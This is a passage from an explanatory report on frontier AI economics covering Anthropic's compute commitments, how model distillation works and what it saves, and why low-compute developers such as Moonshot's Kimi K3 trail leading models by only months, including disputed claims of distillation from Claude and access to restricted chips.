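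Anthropic's own record fits the model less well. In the model, research spending rises in step with sales, but Anthropic's spending on research compute fell to about $0.37 per dollar of sales in the first half of 2026. Its usage limits suggest that sales may have grown faster than it could get chips. Compute spending rose as a share of sales in the third quarter, however, partly because Anthropic's short-term contracts were more expensive.

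The theory also assumes that competitors can't cheaply copy a better product. If they can nearly match the leader's model by training their own on its answers, the leader's spending gives it a shorter advantage. The leader may then spend less, or spend more to release its next model sooner.

Customers already get some of the benefit of the competition. Price cuts on new models and discounts reduced Anthropic's sales by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). That is roughly $105 billion a year, compared with third-quarter sales running at $68 billion a year.

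Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic needs yearly sales in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the money it has committed to compute. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If better methods cut the compute its models need, Anthropic will still owe most of this money. Its compute bill in 2030 will therefore depend partly on how large a market it expected when it signed the contracts, regardless of what its models cost to build by then.

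## How distillation copies a capability

Distillation is the main way to copy a model's abilities cheaply. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and therefore cheaper to run, and developers often distil their own models for that reason alone.

### Probabilities, text and grades

In ordinary pre-training, the right answer at each position is the single token that actually comes next. A developer with full access to a teacher can replace it with the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Training then minimises this loss at each position:

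loss = −Σ q(v) × ln p(v)

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne. If the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, the loss is 0.60. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would fall to its minimum of 0.38. The actual next word shows only that Canberra was right. The teacher's probabilities also show how plausible each alternative was, so the student can learn more from the same text.

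Developers often mix this loss with the ordinary one. Lu and Liu (2026) generally got better students from a mix in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*. But Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that using the teacher's probabilities alone worked about as well as the best mix.

A developer can also train the student on text that the teacher has generated, using the ordinary loss. Each position then shows the student only the token the teacher produced, but the text can include the teacher's reasoning and its final answers. However, the student trains only on the teacher's text, so once it makes a mistake, it has to continue from a point that its training may never have covered.

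On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher grade the student's own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. In the version described by Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, each token earns this reward:

reward = ln q(token) − ln p(token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. Reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer, while this method gives one for every token. Alibaba reported that a Qwen3 student trained this way scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 55.0% for one trained only on the teacher's text.

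A rival with only paid access can normally use only the text the teacher writes. Paid services seldom reveal probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and the rival can't get the teacher's probabilities for text its own student wrote. It can ask the teacher to grade a whole answer, but a single grade carries much less information than a grade for every token. If the teacher is an open-weight model, anyone can run it and use all three methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that authorised distillation, either inside a company or under an open model's licence, involves varying levels of access to the teacher.

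Even the text may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) stresses the importance of protecting the exact reasoning of the company's models. A rival may therefore see only the final answers, or a summary of how the model reached them.

### Who pays for the saving

Distillation saves compute because the student doesn't have to discover for itself everything the teacher learned. But somebody had to train the teacher. Using the earlier rules of thumb for training and inference, the full cost in FLOP is about

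6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the active parameters of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the tokens each trains on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is the compute for running the teacher to write or score the student's training text, and the third is the compute for training the teacher. A developer that uses another company's model as the teacher doesn't need the compute in the third term, although the price of access may cover part of what that training cost.

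*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, to train six smaller open models on 800,000 samples of finished text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts that at about 4 billion tokens. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on the text once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and generating the text with R1 takes about 3 × 10²⁰. The total is less than a three-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1's own training, and would cost around $2,000 at the utilisation and rental price assumed earlier for Kimi K2. The real cost was probably several times higher, because developers usually make more than one pass through the text, discard poor answers and use their chips less efficiently when generating text.

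But the student was already a capable model. It began as Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had pre-trained on about 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much computation as went into R1. The distillation itself cost very little because DeepSeek had already paid to train the teacher and Alibaba had paid for most of the student's training.

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, worked out when distillation is worth the compute it takes. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a scaling law that predicts the student's next-token error from its size, its training tokens and the teacher's error. A teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's error.

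If a teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training does with the same compute. Above a certain compute budget, which is higher for larger students, ordinary training catches up because real text doesn't contain a teacher's mistakes. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student and counts the compute used to train it, ordinary training always produces the better model in these calculations.

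Running the teacher can also take a lot of compute. By the formula above, scoring the training text with a teacher ten times the student's size takes about three times as much compute as training the student on it. A developer training several students can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher improved, the student became less able to match it and eventually got worse. Lu and Liu saw something similar when they paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student, trained on 50 billion tokens, with 24 teachers. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised the student's average test accuracy by 4.3%, while one with 8 billion parameters raised it by 2.8%.

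These are relative gains, so a 4.3% gain raises a score from 40.1% to about 41.8%. The same-size teacher scored 43.2%. A developer that wanted only one model of that size would have done better to keep the teacher, as the scaling law implies.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

An early success was DistilBERT, a 2019 model distilled from Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's ability with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT started with a copy of half of BERT's layers, so some of the saving came from reusing BERT's parameters, which a rival with only paid access to a model can't do.

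The models distilled from R1 are a better guide to what a rival could achieve. Epoch AI says they learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek mentions only training on finished text. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on the first try. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science.

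| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test. It also beat GPT-4o at mathematics, though GPT-4o was not a reasoning model. The student did much worse in science. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and its margin over guessing was less than a fifth of R1's.

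DeepSeek also tested whether a model of 32 billion parameters could do as well without a teacher. It gave the base version of Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. That model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled student of the same size. Training on text from a stronger model therefore helped a model this size much more than reinforcement learning did, and probably took much less computation.

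How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI found that models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. The saving on MATH is weak evidence about general ability, because many models already do well on that test and the training text covered the same kind of problem.

Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens, and so about a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred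 GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably less than tenfold.

### What students lose

Small students can't hold as many facts as larger models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well-known to very obscure. Among 93 open-weight models, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Other researchers have estimated that a model stores about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A student can learn one general method for solving many equations, but it has to store each fact, such as a museum's founding date, separately.

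Better training has done little to change this. If models had become more efficient at storing facts as fast as they have at reasoning, scores at a given model size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Li also found that a model's total parameter count predicts its knowledge better than its active parameter count does. The largest Qwen student has nearly as many active parameters as R1, which is built on DeepSeek-V3, but only about a twentieth of the total. A student connected to a search engine could look up some of the knowledge it lacks if it could identify what it needed to find.

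Distilled models can also be worse at retrieving knowledge they already contain. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 with other versions of the same model on medical codes, patent categories and general facts. The distilled model consistently did worse than a version trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes worse than versions with no reasoning training. Some of its answers included "Wait…" as if a correction would follow, but then continued with the original idea.

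In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models picked up its style much more than its abilities. Models distilled from R1 show that this is no longer true in general, since they can solve competition mathematics, which takes more than style. Their training text contained long worked solutions, and they started from much better base models.

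A distilled model can nearly match its teacher on the kinds of task it practised and still get worse at others. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), Qwen3-32B graded Qwen3-8B's attempts at a narrow set of tasks. The student reached 99.3% of its teacher's score on the kinds of task it had practised. On other kinds, it fell 3.7% below its own score before distillation, even though the teacher was generally better at those too.

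*OpenThoughts* (2025) changed small details of simple logic problems in ways that should not have made them harder, yet the scores of distilled reasoning models swung widely between versions. The distilled models with around 32 billion parameters still did far better on average than much larger models without reasoning training. The distilled models had gained real ability, but it was less dependable than their average scores suggest.

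Students may also divide their effort among problems differently from their teachers. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how much models wrote on various problems with how long people took to solve them. R1's pattern was fairly close to that of people, but its students matched people less well than their base models had. The students also seemed less similar to R1 than their base models were, though that difference could have been due to chance. Because the result concerns how models divide their effort rather than whether they answer correctly, it is only indirect evidence of shallow copying.

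Very small students gain the least. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that training on a teacher's reasoning was reliably worthwhile only from about 7 billion parameters upwards. Wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, so a small student that is often wrong also uses a lot of compute for its size.

Public benchmarks tend to hide these losses because developers can choose training text that resembles the tests. According to *how far behind are open models*, open models in general, distilled or not, were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private tests in May 2026, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

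### Why reinforcement learning is still needed

R1's own ability came largely from reinforcement learning. An early version, R1-Zero, was given no worked examples after pre-training, and trial and error alone raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Someone has to do this kind of training before there is any reasoning to distil. DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning on the student models, but expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

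Distillation may mostly make a student more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested this with students of up to 4 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. Distillation raised every student's average first-try score, but on all three sets that score stayed at or below the share of problems the original student had solved at least once in 32 or 48 tries. One 4-billion-parameter student scored as well with a single attempt after distillation as it had with the best of four attempts before. Models sometimes reach a right answer by luck, so the original students' results over many tries probably overstate their ability.

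Alibaba reported that on-policy distillation, which grades every token, took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by FLOP instead and usually found reinforcement learning more efficient. On a coding test, reinforcement learning took a student of 4 billion parameters to 46.4%. Distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after using more than 70 times as much compute.

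This is partly because the teacher has to process every token the student writes. Reinforcement learning takes about 10 FLOP per student parameter for each token, and distillation adds 2 FLOP per teacher parameter. With a student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion, distillation takes nearly five times as much compute per token as reinforcement learning. Distilled students also wrote longer and longer answers, up to the limit allowed. Distillation from a separate teacher beat reinforcement learning only when the student made one attempt at each problem instead of eight and all the training was in mathematics.

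The results were very different when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the student reached its teacher's score with a fiftieth of the compute that reinforcement learning had used. This doesn't save compute by itself, because the developer has already trained the teacher. But a developer can train one copy in mathematics and another in programming, then distil both into a single model. Liu and colleagues found that this took 42% less compute in total than reinforcement learning on both subjects together. DeepSeek and Moonshot have used similar methods for recent models. A rival can't do this with someone else's closed model, because the method requires the teachers' probabilities and the teachers must be trained copies of the rival's own student.

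### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student can outperform its teacher if it has something the teacher lacks, such as more parameters. Bao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters in mathematics. Each then taught students of all five sizes. Every student larger than its teacher had a best score above the teacher's. Their fitted formula implies that, for a given teacher, a student with ten times as many parameters makes about half as many errors.

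Much of that advantage probably came from ability the larger students already had. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with a teacher its own size, about the same as with direct reinforcement learning. A weak teacher can therefore improve a stronger student but still leave it short of the performance it could reach.

Smaller students usually need more than imitation. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher graded 1.7-billion-parameter students, and imitation alone left them well short of the teacher's performance. When training also used the correctness of the student's answers, which is information that does not depend on the teacher, a smaller student outperformed its teacher.

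One of Liu and colleagues' student models beat its teacher by 11 points in mathematics, but the teacher was a version of the same model. Among commercial models, Lebovic (2026) reports in *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* that GLM 5.1 outscored its alleged teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, on many public benchmarks. GLM's developer, Z.ai, also spends heavily on its own research, so this doesn't show that imitation alone was enough.

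None of these results shows a smaller student outperforming its teacher across a wide range of tasks by imitation alone. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader cheaply, especially on tasks the student was trained on. To get ahead, the follower needs a larger model, better data or more reinforcement learning, and it has to pay for that compute itself.

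## How developers with little compute stay close to the frontier

Developers with a tenth of a leader's compute or less usually trail the best models by only months. If compute decided what a developer could build, they should be much further behind. But these developers can learn from the leaders' discoveries and may have more chips than they disclose, so their results are better evidence about how much compute it takes to catch up than about how much it takes to get ahead.

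### The size of the gap

Most of the strongest developers with little compute are Chinese, and most of them release open-weight models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI outspent them by even more.

The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies, and Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had the computing capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

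Developers in other countries also have small compute budgets. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its developers planned pre-training around 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days. If a B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and runs at 35% of its top speed, that comes to about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Kimi K2's pre-training used.

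### How many months behind

From January to mid-2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. But at the recent rate of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. The four-month figure may be too low, because a lag in months depends heavily on when developers release their models.

Other estimates of the lag range from six weeks to eight months. *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, from Digital Watch, reports how a leading Chinese model did on the overall capability score calculated by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes 70 tests of narrow cyber skills run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 (2026),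 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated the model's lag on the ECI and on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models.

| Measure | Models compared with the frontier | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, average | Best open models, early 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI's overall score | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| AISI's cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
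| ECI, nearest American models | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, fitted trend lines | Chinese models in general | 6.1 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.5 |

The lag is shortest on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming tasks. Chinese developers have concentrated on these skills. The ECI gives more credit for hard tests. On one of the hardest, a set of research-level mathematics problems called FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

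Followers seem to be catching up faster than they used to. The lag AISI measured in cyber capabilities was six to ten months through most of 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. Open models took about 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023 to July 2024), 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and about five or six months to match the first dependable agents.

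Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and each time the leaders had newer models by the time their earlier ones were matched. Public tests are also easy to train for. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but their firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

### What a four-month lag leaves to explain

A lag of some months is what we would expect even if followers had no special advantage. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both developers' compute grows fivefold a year. Software progress is threefold a year and reaches both at once. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year for each of them, and the follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, where

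15ᵗ = 10

This gives t = ln 10/ln 15, which is 0.85 years, or about ten months. A follower that is only four months behind performs as if the leader had 15^(4/12), or about 2.5, times as much compute. The leader actually has ten times as much, so a fourfold gain is left to explain.

The size of the unexplained gain depends on which lag and which rate of software progress we use:

| Lag | Gain to explain, software progress 3-fold a year | Gain to explain, software progress 10-fold a year |
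|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.1-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 6 months | 2.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 8 months | 1.6-fold | none |

If software progress is tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a tenfold compute gap would by itself produce a lag of slightly less than eight months. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests in May 2026, so the puzzle of how they stay so close may come largely from public tests that overstate their abilities. The puzzle would also shrink if followers secretly had a fifth of the leaders' compute instead of a tenth, because the fourfold gain would become twofold.

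But the calculation also assumes that followers learn every new method as soon as the leaders do. If their methods were six months out of date, they would need 1.7 times as much compute for the same result, and the gain that needs explaining would rise from fourfold to sevenfold.

A comparison of two models gives a similar result. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the ECI with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. GPT-5, released nearly six months earlier, scored 150.0 with about 11 times as much. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given score threefold each year, it accounts for a factor of 1.7 over that period and leaves a gap of nearly sevenfold unexplained. If the yearly cut is tenfold, the unexplained gap is about fourfold. GPT-5's training compute is uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction, so the sevenfold gap could be as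 small as twofold or as large as 20-fold.

### Inventing and copying methods

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways a developer with little compute could catch up with the leaders: inventing better methods, copying theirs, and training on their models' outputs. Each helps it catch up only if it gains more than the leaders do, because an improvement that both sides adopt leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

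Scarce compute gives small developers some reason to invent. They have to economise, and a risky new design wastes less compute if it fails, because their training runs are smaller. DeepSeek created both a widely used way to compress the memory that attention needs and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects the leading developers to invent more. They can run more experiments, and some innovations work better at larger scale. They also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

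Followers can copy a leader's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on its release day would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would move ahead in that time. Epoch AI also points out that leaders can copy followers, especially those that publish their methods, and doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap in compute.

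That argument may understate what followers gain. They can learn from a leader's success which directions are worth pursuing, while the leader mostly learns cheaper ways to do what it can already do. Followers also copy one another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention and builds on DeepSeek's method of sharing work among experts, so Moonshot benefited from experiments that DeepSeek paid for.

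### Anthropic's allegations

Epoch AI thinks followers benefit most from training on leaders' outputs (distillation). In theory, the several-fold saving Epoch expects from distillation could account for the whole fourfold gain. Whether it does depends on how much distillation followers actually do.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms by using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Most of the exchanges concerned coding, the use of software tools and multi-step tasks. Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

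Epoch AI reckons that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens. If the other companies' exchanges were as long on average, we can estimate their totals too:

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1 billion |

Even MiniMax's total is tiny compared with the 15.5 trillion tokens used to pre-train Kimi K2, but it is large for post-training. DeepSeek trained its R1 students on about 4 billion tokens, and the researcher Nathan Lambert thinks 100 billion could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges amount to only a small share, less than a fifth, of the 800,000 samples it used for those students.

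Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attribution and that other companies had corroborated some of it, but it did not publish the underlying records. It concluded that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models and is therefore no evidence that export controls have failed. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported the controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The numbers of exchanges show only how much the companies collected. To measure the benefit, we would need to compare the same model trained with and without Claude's outputs, and nobody has published such a comparison.

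### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that technical commentators credited the low cost to R1's design, its heavy use of reinforcement learning, and the engineering DeepSeek developed because of export controls.

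R1 scored 12 points below o1 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used for reasoning models, on a scale where the best score of the period is 100. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025.

The timing also favoured DeepSeek, because post-training for reasoning still took little compute. DeepSeek already had a strong base model in V3, so it could add reinforcement learning without another enormous training run. Once developers use as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, a follower needs far more compute to repeat the leaders' latest step. R1 is therefore good evidence that a new idea can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that a tenfold compute gap makes little difference in general.

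### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a company of about 300 people, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, from The Decoder, reports that a week earlier SemiAnalysis had said Chinese developers had too little compute to reach the frontier. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, more than three times as many as in Kimi K2. The active parameters are those in the parts of the model that every token uses and in the 16 experts, out of 896 in a layer, that each token passes through.

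Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that changes to the design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. One change is to attention, which ordinarily compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. In about three-quarters of its layers, K3 instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, somewhat as the older LSTM did. A summary loses detail, so the remaining layers still use attention over the whole text. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* calculates that, for long texts, this design needs up to 3.9 times less memory than a version that uses DeepSeek's compressed attention throughout.

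Another change lets later layers directly use the results of much earlier ones. In an ordinary model, each layer receives a running total of all earlier results, which dilutes the early ones. Moonshot also found a better way to spread tokens evenly among experts, which keeps some chips from sitting idle while others are overloaded.

Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold gain over K2, which came out a year earlier. The standard estimate of software progress is threefold a year, so by its own figure Moonshot roughly kept up with the field in pre-training. Its overall progress may have been faster, because the figure probably leaves out most gains from post-training.

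K3's results were close to the best. Moonshot AI acknowledged that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and independent scores agree:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.9 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.1 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7 | $1.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.1 | – |

R1 had been famous for being cheap, but K3 was only 10% cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's Dean Ball found K3 "very token hungry", meaning it wrote a lot of text to finish a task. Prices include profit, so they are a poor measure of compute, but they are no evidence that K3 does the same work with a tenth of the resources.

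K3 looks better still in Moonshot's own published results, where it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none were demanding tests of mathematics or cybersecurity.

### How much compute K3 took

Moonshot's announcement gives no token count, so K3's training compute can only be estimated as a range. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's business with corporate customers, offered a hint. According to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, Huang told reporters that Moonshot's training algorithm makes 20 trillion tokens do the work of 40 trillion. That may have been only an illustration, but if K3 did train on 20 trillion tokens, the usual rule gives

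6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At the utilisation and rental price assumed earlier for Kimi K2, this would cost about $20 million. With K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, the total would be about 10²⁵ FLOP, and with 40 trillion it would be 2.5 × 10²⁵. None of these figures includes post-training, which was probably substantial. Moonshot created 51 million temporary simulated computers to train and test K3.

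On the middle estimate, K3 used four times as much pre-training compute as K2. That was a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-5 and little more than a hundredth of that used to train GPT-6 Astra. But most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so some of K3's closest competitors may have used less than eight times as much compute as K3. Moonshot's disadvantage was perhaps smaller in its final training run than in total compute.

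Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a larger base model as well as more reinforcement learning because it did not think small budgets were enough to keep up. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that open developers have improved post-training and long reasoning but kept their base models at around a trillion parameters. It expects better post-training of similar base models to yield similar results, with the best closed models pulling further ahead. DeepSeek chose differently with V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token.

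So Moonshot, which had seemed to prove compute unnecessary, argued for using more of it. The company has a commercial reason to praise its own design, but it also used scarce compute on the larger model.

### Whether Moonshot copied Claude

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build K3. He presented no evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the accusation and said its companies had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

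Moonshot denied that K3 was a copy. One of its employees, Randy Xia, joked that training a new frontier model in the 15 days since Fable 5's release would be a world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia dated the release to 1 July, but scaling01 says Fable 5 launched 37 days before K3. Five weeks is still probably too short to design and pre-train a model of K3's size, but it is long enough for some extra post-training, and Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models before Fable 5 came out.

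Outside researchers mostly doubted that distillation could be the main explanation for K3's results. Michiel Bakker, of MIT and Google DeepMind, thought them "impossible to explain through distillation alone". K3 led every closed model in a blind comparison of web-page designs, a result that imitating those models would not easily produce. Moonshot also had to develop and train an unfamiliar design at a scale no open developer had tried. It did use distillation in post-training, but from nine teacher models it had built itself, covering three kinds of task at three levels of reasoning effort. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations.

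K3's weakness in cyber attacks suggests a different reading. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24% but far below the 76% average of the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in about half the cases. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

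The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's outputs. That could explain why K3 was weak at cyber attacks, since Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with them and Claude's outputs would contain few good examples. But K3 was also weak at research-level mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. Both weaknesses would make just as much sense if Moonshot had concentrated on programming and office work.

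Moonshot probably gained something from Claude if Anthropic's February figures are right, but it also did a great deal of original work. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the fourfold gain came from each.

### Chips from abroad

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. The United States had reaffirmed in May its ban on selling that generation of chips to Chinese companies, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips through extensive smuggling networks.

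Moonshot may not have needed to smuggle anything. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis credits K3 to a very talented small team, but points out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. If Moonshot did so, K3's success shows that Chinese companies can get compute despite export controls. It would be much weaker evidence that a developer can do without compute.

Moonshot's shortage of compute became more obvious once people were using K3. Within 48 hours of the launch, demand approached the limit of its chips, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers. DeepMind's Anika Somaia, quoted in The Decoder, thinks a small team with good judgement can build a frontier model with much less compute but may still lack the money to run it for users. Releasing the weights partly solves this problem. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that other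 companies can then host the model on chips they have already bought.

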